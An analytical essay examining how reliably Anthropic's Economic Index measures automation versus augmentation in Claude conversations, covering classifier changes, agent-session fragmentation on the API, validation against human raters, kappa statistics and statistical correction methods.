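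The same problem affects other API measures. Anthropic's classifier rated 67% of tasks on Claude.ai as successful in November, compared with 49% on the API. Anthropic suggests that longer conversations may help users reach a solution. The API rate may also be lower because a classifier shown only the third of six exchanges is rating an unfinished task. The August API sample came from customers who accounted for only about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic, so even perfect labels would have described only part of business use.

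Coding agents split the work into even more records. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to fix a fault in a login page. The agent reads some files, changes one, runs the tests, gets an error, changes another file and runs the tests again. Labelled as one session, this is clearly Directive. If each call is labelled separately, the task becomes a dozen or more records with a mixture of labels. Only the first contains the programmer's instruction. The call that returns the test error resembles a Feedback Loop, except that no person relayed the error, and a call that returns only the contents of a file may fit none of the five categories.

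This may be why the API figures changed so much in February 2026. In its March report, Anthropic says automation "decreased sharply" in API traffic. It also says Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic and splits coding work into smaller calls, each labelled as a distinct task. Anthropic doesn't link the two findings in the main text. PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, but gives no evidence.

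The same report describes augmentation on the API as having increased only slightly. If automation fell sharply while augmentation rose slightly, the share of records that fit neither group must have grown. In an invented example, automation goes from 75% to 60% of all records, augmentation from 13% to 15%, and unlabelled records from 12% to 25%. Automation falls by 15 points as a share of all records, but only from 85% to 80% of labelled records. A large increase in fragments from coding agents would produce this pattern, though the inference depends on "sharply" and "slightly", which are imprecise.

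The fall in the API's measured automation share is unlikely to mean that businesses had begun to work more collaboratively with Claude, because they were adopting agents that work alone for long stretches at the same time. Anthropic doesn't believe it means that either, and describes coding as moving from augmentative use in chat to "more automated workflows" on the API. If the explanation above is right, more delegation to agents lowers the measured share, so the series can't be used to track delegation until the unit changes.

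### The Claude.ai series

The chat figures are more comparable over time, because the unit has stayed the same.

| Sample | Labelled by | Directive | Automation | Augmentation | Automation among labelled conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | 27% | 41% | 56% | 42% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| August 2025, relabelled | Sonnet 3.7 | – | 45% | – | – |
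| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 45% | 52% | 46% |
| February 2026 | – | – | 44% | 53% | 45% |

The 44% for February comes from Business Data Solutions and is consistent with the 53% augmentation that PPC Land reports. Anthropic itself says only that augmentation increased slightly, because of small rises in Validation and Learning. The series stops at February for now. In its June report, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and combined chat with Cowork. The report's main text gives no overall automation share, and a figure for the combined data wouldn't be comparable with the earlier ones.

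Directive's share swings more widely than that of automation as a whole. It rose by 12 points between January and August 2025 while automation rose by 8, so about 4 points of the Directive increase came from Feedback Loop, which fell from 14% to 10%. In November Feedback Loop went back up to 13%. Some of this could be a real change in how people use AI for coding. Between the first sample and August, tasks that involve creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of use and debugging shrank from 16.1% to 13.3%. But a different model might easily draw the line between Directive and Feedback Loop differently, and the published definitions that separate them have changed. The automation total is the safer series to follow, even though Anthropic gave more prominence to the jump in Directive from 27% to 39%.

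### Whether a new classifier explains it

Anthropic labelled its sample from February and March 2025 with Sonnet 3.7, a Claude model, and its August sample with the newer Sonnet 4. Because the change of model complicated the comparison, Anthropic also labelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7. The automation share was 45% with Sonnet 3.7 and 49% with Sonnet 4. The conversations were identical, so the four-point difference is entirely due to the model.

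Directive use still rose significantly when Sonnet 3.7 labelled both periods. Using the same model for both makes this the best evidence in the series that people really delegated more over the spring and summer of 2025. It also suggests that the rise was smaller than the headline figure. From 41% in January, automation rose by eight points with Sonnet 4's labels and by four with Sonnet 3.7's. Even the four-point rise is uncertain. Handa and colleagues published their paper before Sonnet 3.7 came out, so an older model must have produced the original January labels, and it may have had its own biases.

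The relabelling also undermines the September report's most quotable result, that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. With the older model's labels, automation was at 45%, so augmentation could have been behind only if more than a tenth of the conversations had gone unlabelled. That share has been 3% or 4% on Claude.ai, so augmentation would almost certainly still have been ahead in August.

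For the November data Anthropic switched again, to Sonnet 4.5. Automation fell from 49% to 45%, exactly the size of the gap between the two models in August. The change since August has two parts:

change reported = (November by Sonnet 4.5 − August by Sonnet 4.5) + (August by Sonnet 4.5 − August by Sonnet 4)

The first bracket is the change in how people used Claude, and the second is the effect of the new classifier. Anthropic published their sum, a fall of four percentage points. The size of the real change depends on how much automation Sonnet 4.5 would have found in the August conversations. If it would have found 45%, as Sonnet 3.7 did, use didn't change. If it would have found 49%, as Sonnet 4 did, the whole fall is real. If it would have found 52%, the real fall was larger than four points.

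Running the August sample through Sonnet 4.5, or the November sample through Sonnet 4, would have settled this. Anthropic discloses the switch in a note but mentions no rerun, saying only that it had previously found differences between models to be "modest". A four-point difference would be modest in a rough description of how people use Claude, but it would be as large as the reported change.

In the main text, Anthropic supports its reading of the November data by describing the shift as broad-based, with augmentation up across many kinds of occupation. In September it had used a similar point to argue more narrowly that if Directive use rises within most occupational categories, a change in the balance between those categories can't be the whole cause. But a broad shift doesn't rule out a change of classifier as the cause. A model slightly more likely to label conversations as iteration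 would do so for lawyers' conversations as well as programmers', so a new classifier would be expected to produce a broad shift too.

The January report also concludes that the underlying trend is still towards greater automation, because 45% was above the 41% of a year earlier. The evidence for this is weak. If August was really 45%, the series runs 41%, 45%, 45%, 44%, so the share rose once and then barely changed. The three-point difference between the start and the end is also smaller than the shift a single change of model has produced.

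### What else changed between the samples

Anthropic suggests that new product features may explain the November fall. Since August it had added file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how Claude handles their workflows. Anthropic proposes that these may have encouraged people to collaborate more, but they could just as well have had the opposite effect, so they aren't much support for a fall. Someone whose preferences Claude remembers has less to correct, and someone who can get a finished spreadsheet from one request may see no need for a second.

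The new features during the earlier rise were web search, launched in March 2025, and Research mode, launched in April. They changed what people asked for, with searching electronic sources rising from 0.03% to 0.49% of use and internet research from 0.003% to 0.27%. But these tasks together make up less than 1% of conversations, so they can't directly account for a rise of four percentage points, let alone eight.

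New users are a more promising explanation, because they delegate more. In February, according to Business Data Solutions, 38.1% of newer users' labelled conversations were Directive, against 29.4% for people who had been on Claude for six months or more. Adding Feedback Loop conversations brings the automation share to about 50% for newer users and 42% for longer-term users. An influx of new users should therefore raise the overall automation share.

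This effect is limited, however. The two groups differ by just over eight points, so if newcomers grew from 40% to 60% of conversations, automation would rise by less than two points. To explain the whole reported rise of eight points, Claude.ai would have had to go from having only experienced users to having only new ones. Explaining half of it would take a smaller but still large change. These estimates assume that the gap between newcomers and older users was about the same in 2025 as in 2026, which may not be right.

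February 2026 was a natural test, because the sample coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, but automation fell by one percentage point. Either something else must have offset the newcomers' effect, or there were too few of them to change the automation share noticeably.

The same data count against one of Anthropic's explanations for the 2025 rise, that people learn with practice to hand over whole tasks. If that were so, experienced users would delegate more than beginners, but they delegate less. Anthropic acknowledges this. The evidence isn't conclusive, since early adopters differ from later ones in other respects and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. But if experience affects the automation share, it seems more likely to lower it.

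The automation share also depends on where users live. Anthropic compared countries in August 2025 and found that those with less Claude use per head automated more, even after it adjusted for their different tasks. Each one-unit increase in its usage index (a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population) went with about three percentage points less automation. Fast growth in low-use countries would therefore raise the global automation share. Gender could matter too. In the survey data from its June report, Anthropic found that women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's in comparable occupations. If women's share of users grew by ten points, that alone would lower automation by about 0.7 points. None of these effects is big, but several could add up to a change of the size reported in November.

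The mix of tasks is a weaker explanation for the first rise. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of Claude.ai use in the first sample and 36.9% in August 2025, so coding's share had barely changed. Within that category, new code gained share from debugging, which a comparison of broad occupations wouldn't detect. But that shift would mainly move use from Feedback Loop to Directive, and both count as automation.

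Coding did begin to move out of the chat product after August. In the March report, Anthropic estimates that computer and mathematical tasks lost 18% of their share of Claude.ai use between August and February, while their share of API traffic grew by 14%. That fall would leave them at about 30% of chat, but the same report gives their share as 35%, apparently because that figure uses a newer set of occupational codes. The occupational series therefore also has a break.

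Suppose coding's share of chat use did fall by six or seven percentage points, and coding conversations were 30 points more automated than the others, which is a generous guess. Automation on Claude.ai would then fall by about two points, which is half the drop reported for November and more than the drop in February. So even if the labelling had no problems, part of the decline could come from programmers taking their most delegated work elsewhere.

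This is a more serious problem for claims about control than its size suggests, because both published automation series could fall while everyone who switches products hands over more of their work. A programmer who used to paste code into a chat and now gives the job to Claude Code is delegating more than before, which is consistent with the gap in autonomy between the two products. That programmer's automated conversations disappear from the Claude.ai data, which lowers the automation share there. In the API data, the same work appears as fragments that may not count as automation either.

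### What a sound trend would need

The simplest remedy is to freeze the classifier, so that the same model with the same prompt labels every sample. A frozen model would still make mistakes, but if it made the same ones each time, they would largely cancel out in comparisons between periods. The classifier can't stay frozen forever, because companies retire old models, and a model from early 2025 might mislabel the long agent sessions of late 2026.

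When the classifier has to change, the old and new models should both label at least one sample. Statisticians do something similar when the basket of goods in a price index changes, pricing both baskets in the same month and linking the two series there. Anthropic labelled a sample with both models once, for August 2025, and the result changed the reading of the whole series. Relabelling samples from both sides of the switch would be better, because the gap between two models may depend on the conversations. For example, if Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 differed mainly on editing, the gap would grow as editing became more common.

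A fixed reference set would catch smaller changes, including edits to the prompt. Every new classifier would label the same few thousand conversations before being used on fresh data. If the automation share of the set moved, the classifier would have to be the cause, because the conversations hadn't changed. Adding human labels to the set could also help correct for the classifier's errors. Privacy makes it hard to keep ordinary conversations for this purpose, but a modest version seems feasible. Anthropic already tested its January measures on chats that users had submitted with feedback, which its researchers have permission to read, and on internal and synthetic data for the API.

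None of this would correct for the changing mix of users and tasks. Anthropic could do that by calculating what the automation share would have been if coding, coursework and newcomers had kept the weights they had in some base month. It made a similar adjustment when it compared countries, estimating how much automation to expect from each country's tasks and looking at the remaining difference. The same calculation across time would show how much of a change came from people using Claude differently for the same work.

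For agents, the unit to label has to be the whole session. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read whole interactive sessions and sort them by goal, then compared the labels with automatic records of what happened in them. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The labels describe the kind of work rather than how much of it was delegated, but they show that a classifier can treat an agent's job as a single unit.

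Following people across products would also help. For its survey, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code together, so that each person's sample reflected their normal mix of products. Repeating this every few months with the same users and the same classifier would count the programmer who moved from chat to Claude Code as a person who now delegates more.

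## How well the labels agree with human judgement

People have to read transcripts to determine which of two classifiers is closer to human judgement, because relabelling a sample with a second model can only show that the two disagree. The main published check of the five labels is a short paragraph in an appendix by Handa and colleagues. Human raters assessed 150 conversations that the classifier had already labelled, and judged the label to be the best of the five in 136 of them (90.7%).

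All 150 conversations came from users who had submitted feedback on Claude.ai, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets its researchers read those conversations. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use, but considered them more reliable than the public datasets. Someone who rates an answer may also have typed their opinion of it into the chat, which would make the label easier to choose. But feedback may also come disproportionately from conversations that went wrong, and those can be long and muddled, which would make them harder to label.

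Even for a random sample, 90.7% would only be an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for percentages near 100). The classifier could therefore have been wrong about anywhere from one conversation in eighteen to one in seven.

Handa and colleagues don't report how often two raters agreed with each other. They also give no table of the 14 mistakes, so readers can't tell which labels the classifier confused. They don't report accuracy for individual categories either, and 150 conversations would be too few to measure it well. Feedback Loop made up about 14% of conversations at the time, so perhaps 21 of the 150 had that label. If raters had accepted the label for 19 of those, the 95% interval for that category would run from 71% to 97%. Validation, the smallest category, may have contributed only a handful of conversations.

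The paper offers two further pieces of evidence for its classifications, but neither covers the interaction labels. One is earlier testing of Clio, the tool Handa and colleagues used to run the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the accuracy figures from that testing apply only to labels for a conversation's topic. The other is a reanalysis in which Handa and colleagues assigned occupational tasks to groups of similar conversations instead of single ones. The two methods produced nearly the same shares for broad occupational categories, with correlations of at least 0.95, but for individual tasks the correlation was as low as 0.47.

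The human check also covers only one classifier and one product. Anthropic has changed the model several times since, and its January 2026 validation account covers only the nine new measures. For those, Anthropic compared the classifier with a human researcher on a small set of transcripts and looked mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning that higher scores go with more of what is being measured. That is enough to rank occupations or countries, but not to support a figure such as "45% of conversations are automation", because a classifier that adds ten points to every occupation's automation share still ranks them correctly. There seems to be no published human check of the five labels on API records or agent sessions, which are least like the chats in the original sample.

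### Seeing the label first

The raters in the 2025 check judged a label the classifier had already chosen, which can raise agreement. For example, Directive and Task Iteration are both defensible labels for the email that a user wants more casual. A rater asked whether Directive is the best label may well say yes, but might also have said yes if asked about Task Iteration instead.

A hypothetical example shows how much agreement could rise when raters see the classifier's answer before choosing a label. Suppose 70 of every 100 conversations are clear and the other 30 fit two labels equally well. The classifier gets 68 of the clear ones right. A rater who doesn't see its answers will match it on about half of the ambiguous ones, or 15. A rater who sees them first might accept 24. Agreement is then 83% for the first rater and 92% for the second, with the same classifier. The real effect could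 be smaller, and a rater looking for mistakes might even reject labels they would have chosen on their own, but the published figure doesn't rule out a large effect.

Blind labelling by two people would also limit how well any classifier could score, because when the two choose different labels, the classifier can match at most one of them. If they agree on 75% of conversations, its average match with them can't exceed 87.5%. For a classifier to match blind raters 90.7% of the time, the raters would have to agree with each other at least 81% of the time, and it's far from obvious that people agree that often on labels like these.

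### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who label at random will still agree on some conversations. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a classifier independently sort 100 chats.

| | Classifier: automation | Classifier: augmentation | Total |
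|---|---|---|---|
| Person: automation | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Person: augmentation | 5 | 52 | 57 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. If each had kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random, both would have chosen automation 18.5% of the time (0.43 × 0.43) and augmentation 32.5% of the time (0.57 × 0.57), so chance agreement is 51%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.80.

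Now suppose the records come from the API, where automation made up 87% of labelled records in August 2025. The person and the classifier again agree on 90 out of 100 records. Both call 82 automation and 8 augmentation, and the 10 disagreements are split evenly between the two directions. Chance agreement rises to 77%, and kappa falls to 0.56. On a widely used scale, agreement drops from "substantial" to "moderate", although the raw percentage is the same. The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, because the classifier has mislabelled 5 of only 13 augmentation records. An accuracy figure from chat therefore can't be assumed to hold for the API.

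Nobody can calculate a proper kappa for the 150 conversations because the raters didn't choose labels independently. Chance agreement would be lower with five labels than with two, perhaps about 25%. Agreement of 90.7% would then give a kappa of 0.88, which is very high for a judgement about what someone wanted from a conversation.

### How people and models do on similar labels

In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models independently label 6,113 questions that students had typed to chatbots, using four existing schemes with between 5 and 18 categories. Three people familiar with one of the learning platforms also labelled a tenth of its questions. On those questions, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.472 among the people and 0.532 among the models, both in the moderate range. Kappa can be artificially low when a few categories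 dominate, so the researchers also calculated a statistic that is less sensitive to this. It was 0.560 for the people and 0.604 for the models, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

The students' questions were probably harder to label than whole conversations on Claude.ai, because the raters saw single messages without the rest of the exchange and most of the schemes had more than five categories. The kappa of 0.47 is therefore not an estimate for Anthropic's labels, but it is a reason not to assume a human agreement rate above 81% without evidence.

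How much raters agreed also depended on the scheme. One student asked why a drag force couldn't be used for a shear stress and then substituted into an equation. Under one scheme, all 11 models and all three people gave the question the same label because it asked for a reason. Under another, the models split six to five between two labels, and the three people each chose a different one. The first scheme relies on keywords, and the student had typed "why". A scheme that follows the wording can produce excellent agreement even when the wording doesn't reveal what the student needed. The word "explain" may raise agreement on Anthropic's Learning category in the same way.

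Models can also agree on a wrong label, and comparing their labels won't reveal the error. One scheme had a category called "interface" for questions about the learning software. When a student asked to see a programming interface, all 11 models chose that category, though the question was about the programming task.

The scheme with 18 categories also used one label for requests that could be either automation or augmentation. The label covered both a student who wanted the chatbot to go through all the steps and one who typed "can u do it". Neagu and colleagues object that this mixes requests for clarification with attempts to hand over the task. Anthropic's scheme has separate labels for the two, Learning and Directive, but the classifier still has to tell them apart when the wording is similar.

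Neagu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the categories affects the labels, which matters because the order in Anthropic's prompt is apparently fixed. They shuffled the categories for three models, found statistically significant agreement between the original and shuffled versions, and concluded that the models didn't depend on the order. That conclusion is a little too strong, because significant agreement only means that the two sets of labels match better than chance would predict. The order could still have a modest effect.

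*Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used registry records instead of chats, but its categories came closer to questions of control. Six language models and two people read the records of 15 clinical trials involving AI and marked each of 29 categories true, false or uncertain. Agreement was highest on whether the AI was a tool, where an average of 7.6 of the eight raters gave the same answer. It was lowest on whether humans oversaw the AI's actions, at 4.1 of eight. With three possible answers, at least three of the eight raters must match, so 4.1 isn't far above the minimum. Three of the five categories with the lowest agreement concerned how the human and the AI interacted.

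In one trial to reduce infants' exposure to tobacco smoke, for example, an expert system tailored letters to parents who smoked. The record had no information on whether a health professional read the letters before they were sent, so a rater could only guess about oversight or answer "uncertain". Chat transcripts also usually don't show whether a person checked the output before it was used.

The human raters chose "uncertain" more often than the models did, even though the prompt told every rater to use it when information was insufficient. The sample was small, Woolley and colleagues had deliberately included difficult trials, and five of the six models were small ones that run on local hardware. Still, the result is consistent with the classifier's rare use of "None" on Claude.ai. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that Claude will judge every conversation if the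 question requires it, even with little evidence, and recommends adding an explicit way to opt out. The clinical-trials study suggests that adding one may not be enough, because models underuse it.

### What errors do to the automation share

An error rate of about 10% doesn't mean that the automation share is off by ten points, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The effect depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true automation conversations that the classifier labels automation. Specificity is the share of true augmentation conversations that it labels augmentation. The observed automation share contains the automation that the classifier caught and the augmentation that it mislabelled:

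observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Handa and colleagues observed 43% automation. The table gives the true share for three classifiers that are each right about 90% of the time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | True automation share |
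|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 / 0.80 | 41% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.29 / 0.81 | 36% |
| 86% | 95% | 0.38 / 0.81 | 47% |

The published figure is nearly right if the errors are symmetric, but it could be seven points too high or four points too low if they mostly go in one direction. The missing table of mistakes matters so much because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which is the case.

A cruder estimate assumes that the 150 conversations were representative and, as the extreme case, that all 14 mistakes went in the same direction. The net error would then be 9.3 percentage points, so an observed automation share of 43% would correspond to a true share of either 34% or 52%. If it were 52%, automation would have been more common than augmentation from the start.

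Some mistakes, such as confusing Directive with Feedback Loop, don't affect the total because both labels count as automation. So when the labels are sorted into only two groups, automation and augmentation, they must be at least 90.7% accurate by the raters' standard. But six of the ten possible pairs of labels have one label in each group, including the pairs that seem easiest to confuse, such as Feedback Loop with Task Iteration, and Directive with Learning. An error rate of 10% is therefore a bit pessimistic if we take the human check at face value, and reasonable if blind raters would have agreed less often.

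Errors in task labels probably lean in one direction. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) describes work by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, who compared the tasks that classifiers find in chat logs with the tasks that workers report in a survey. The top 5% of tasks made up 19% of AI use in the survey but 57% in the chat data, and the correlation between the two measures was below 0.4. The proposed explanation is that the classification step assigns too many conversations to generic tasks.

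Human raters could easily miss this problem. Handa and colleagues also tested their task labels on 150 examples, and found that 86% of conversations had an acceptable label at the most detailed level. If the classifier assigns a lawyer's contract to a general task about editing documents, a rater may well accept it. Thousands of such labels can badly distort the totals, even if each one is acceptable. Some of the gap may come from the survey, which relies on workers' memories and covers only their work. None of this proves that the interaction labels lean one way, but a rater who checks labels one at a time would struggle to tell whether they do.

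In comparisons over time, constant error rates make a change look smaller than it is. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a real rise of five points appears as a rise of four. Error rates that change between samples are a more serious problem. If true automation is 45% and a new classifier's specificity drops from 93% to 86%, measured automation rises by nearly four points with no change in behaviour. Measured automation differs by about that much between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 on the same conversations. Checking each model's labels on 150 conversations would probably not reveal such a drop in specificity, because the interval around each accuracy figure is about nine points wide.

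### When the conclusion depends on the model

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors of this kind lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying the ideology of a political text, with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses, and compared each result with the one from the original human labels.

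The best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The error rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for ideology and framing under some set-ups. Missed effects were more common than false ones. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, a researcher could still get a significant result by choosing a particular combination of model and prompt.

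These figures shouldn't be applied directly to the Economic Index. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Baumann and colleagues found that stronger models lower the risk but don't remove it. They also measured error by whether a result reached statistical significance, which matters little for a headline percentage from a million conversations. In a sample that large, almost any difference is significant, including one created by the classifier.

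The strongest predictor of the risk was how close a result was to the threshold for significance, and error rates approached 70% for the results closest to it. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, and the model's accuracy on the task for only 8%. High accuracy on a validation sample is therefore only weak evidence that any particular comparison is right. Large differences between groups will usually remain if the classifier changes, but small ones may not. This is a reason to trust the finding that API use is more automated than chat, at least as a description of the records, and to doubt a four-point change from one season to the next.

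Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between how well human raters agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions on it. So even with a good kappa for Anthropic's five labels, the classifier's remaining errors could distort a comparison.

### Correcting the share with a small human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between a million machine labels and a few hundred human ones. They can have people label a random sample of the same conversations, measure how far the classifier is off, and adjust the total. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

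corrected share = classifier's share in the full sample + (human share − classifier's share) in the small sample

Suppose a classifier finds 43% automation in a million conversations, and people label 1,000 of them blind. In that sample, the classifier also finds 43% but the people find 39%, so the corrected share for the full million is 39%. If the classifier and the people disagree on 10% of the sample, the margin of error is about 1.9 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 3.0 points, so the classifier's labels add information even though they are biased. With only 150 human labels, the margin on the corrected share would be about 5 points.

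Comparing two periods requires a human-labelled sample from each, and the uncertainty in both samples affects the estimated change. With 1,000 labels per period, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.7 points, small enough to confirm a real change of four points. With 150 per period, the margin would be about 7 points, small enough to confirm only a change as large as the eight points Anthropic reported for January to August 2025.

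Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, such as a test of whether automation shares predict wages. The researcher sets each conversation's chance of going to a human in advance, and can make it higher for difficult or rare ones. The researcher then weights each human correction by the inverse of that chance, so a conversation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection represents a hundred like it. This would help with Validation, because a purely random sample would contain very few cases of it.

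In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correcting for the classifier's errors with design-based supervised learning or a related method brought false positives down to the expected level, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Many effects are no longer statistically significant once the analysis counts those errors as uncertainty. In the same tests, analyses that used 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and machine labels without a correction.

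All these methods assume that the people label correctly and that the researcher knows how the conversations were selected. Anthropic's feedback conversations don't meet the second assumption, because users chose whether to give feedback. A correction estimated from them might make the figure for ordinary conversations more or less accurate.

### Who could run a better check

Privacy is the main obstacle to checking the labels against human judgement, since nobody at Anthropic reads ordinary conversations for this research. Researchers could instead use public data such as WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) already sorts 37,845 of these conversations into topics such as writing and practical guidance. However, no published study seems to have applied Anthropic's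 five labels to WildChat and compared the results with blind human labels.

For a 2025 study that classified emotional conversations, Anthropic ran two pilots on the WildChat dataset in which people labelled some of the conversations by hand. It looked at how often the raters agreed with one another and how well the automated labels did. The same method would work for automation and augmentation, since nothing in it is specific to emotional topics.

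*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) analyses 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Its researchers set aside 590 conversations for developing their classifier and another 756 for validating it. They drew these conversations from 82 countries at all income levels. Keeping the two sets apart prevents the common error of adjusting a prompt to fit certain examples and then reporting its accuracy on the same examples. Handa and colleagues don't mention whether they used any of their 150 conversations to refine their prompt.

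In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use their own questions to study its usage data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered the groups' questions for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and totals. The pilot tested whether independent research was possible without exposing private chats. It didn't compare the five labels with human judgement, and couldn't have done so on the Claude data, because the researchers never saw a conversation.

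The pilot produced evidence that a check on one set of conversations may not carry over to another. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and see whether the answers were right. Some questions that performed well there gave misleading categories on Claude data, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the classifier. A check on conversations with user feedback could also fail to carry over. Any future relabelling of WildChat would measure the classifier's errors on WildChat but give only an indication of its errors elsewhere.

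METR tested Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take without AI by comparing them with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, and the test didn't require reading the chats. The interaction labels have no such obvious benchmark, because there is no measured record of whether a person collaborated. The closest equivalent would be to ask users, soon after a conversation, how they had divided the work.

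The company that publishes the percentages has also done the only human check of them so far. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the researcher Anka Reuel on company usage reports in general: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which has combined seven existing datasets into a collection of 24,521 conversations with 52 models, including Claude, all shared with the users' consent. If two people each labelled the same 1,000 conversations blind, spending three minutes on each one, they would need about 100 hours in total. That would be enough to publish the first figure for agreement between raters on the five labels, and a table showing which labels the classifier confuses.

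## Other ways of labelling the same interactions

Even if two people always agreed on which of the five labels to apply, the labels could still be a poor guide to how much control users keep. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and academic researchers have also sorted conversations by other criteria, and the results can differ widely. Anthropic labelled 44% of Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 as automation. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a different scale and counted only 18% of Claude.ai conversations from April and May as mainly the AI's work.

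### How many decisions the user leaves to the model

Anthropic introduced its AI autonomy rating in January 2026. A classifier reads the transcript, as it does for the five categories, and scores from 1 to 5 how far the user leaves decisions to Claude. An interaction labelled automation can score lower than one labelled augmentation. The one-shot translation counts as automation but leaves Claude little to decide. Someone who spends an afternoon designing a game with Claude is iterating, which counts as augmentation, yet Claude may choose most of the rules, the artwork and the code.

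The rating, like the other measures introduced in January, was checked only for directional accuracy, so its overall average of 3.4 in November 2025 means little on its own.

API traffic is more automated than chat, but it scores lower for autonomy. This makes sense if many API tasks are handed over completely but leave Claude little to decide, as when a program sends it thousands of emails to sort into six folders. Some of the difference may also arise because each API record is a single prompt and response, which has room for fewer decisions than a whole conversation. Across countries, though, automation and autonomy are both lower where people use Claude more.

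In its June report, Anthropic used the rating to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork, and found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people make in the two settings. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. The other two thirds, or roughly a quarter of a point, came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they made the same kinds of output. Autonomy was higher there for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets. The blog posts that took a median of 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code fit this pattern.

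Better models explain only part of this gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran on the smaller Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people who choose Claude Code may delegate more in any product.

The rating could also depend on how much of the work the transcript shows. When Claude writes an article in chat, it may choose an angle and a structure without comment. In Claude Code, the transcript might also contain a plan, several searches and two discarded drafts, which would make the same decisions easier to see. The gap of 0.37 is only 9% of the scale's range, so even a small bias of this kind would matter.

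The June data also suggest that users don't necessarily become less involved when the model does more work. Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn in conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations as in those about lower-paid ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. A single scale from automation to augmentation can't easily represent a conversation in which the model does more work and the user is also more involved.

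### What the user wants and what the model does

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, separates the user's goal from the AI's action, two things that Anthropic's categories mix together. A language model identified each separately in about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a representative sample, and half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. If someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, the goal is to repair plumbing and the AI's action is to explain. If someone asks for an advertisement, the goal and the action are both to write advertising.

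The labels came from a list of 332 work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. GPT-4o first summarised the goal and the action in several wordings, and a program ranked all 332 activities by how close they were in meaning to those summaries. GPT-4o then worked down the ranking, twenty activities at a time, and marked every one that applied. A typical conversation received about three activities for the goal and six for the action. Because GPT-4o didn't have to choose a "primary" activity, this method avoids the problem that Anthropic's single label has with conversations that change direction.

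Tomlinson and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels for 195 conversations. Kappa was about 0.51 between people, and about 0.40 between people and the model on conversations held out from tuning. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but only because almost all of the 332 activities are irrelevant to any given conversation. The kappas look worse than the 90.7% agreement that Handa and colleagues reported for the five categories, but they are more informative because they show how much people disagree with each other.

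In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no activity in common. They can differ because the AI assisted with a task that the user kept, as with the dripping tap, or because the AI provided a service. When a user gathers information and the AI provides it, for example, those are different activities even if the user has no further task to do. Some of the mismatches will also be labelling errors, since the kappa was 0.40. The 40% therefore can't be read as the share of conversations of the first kind alone.

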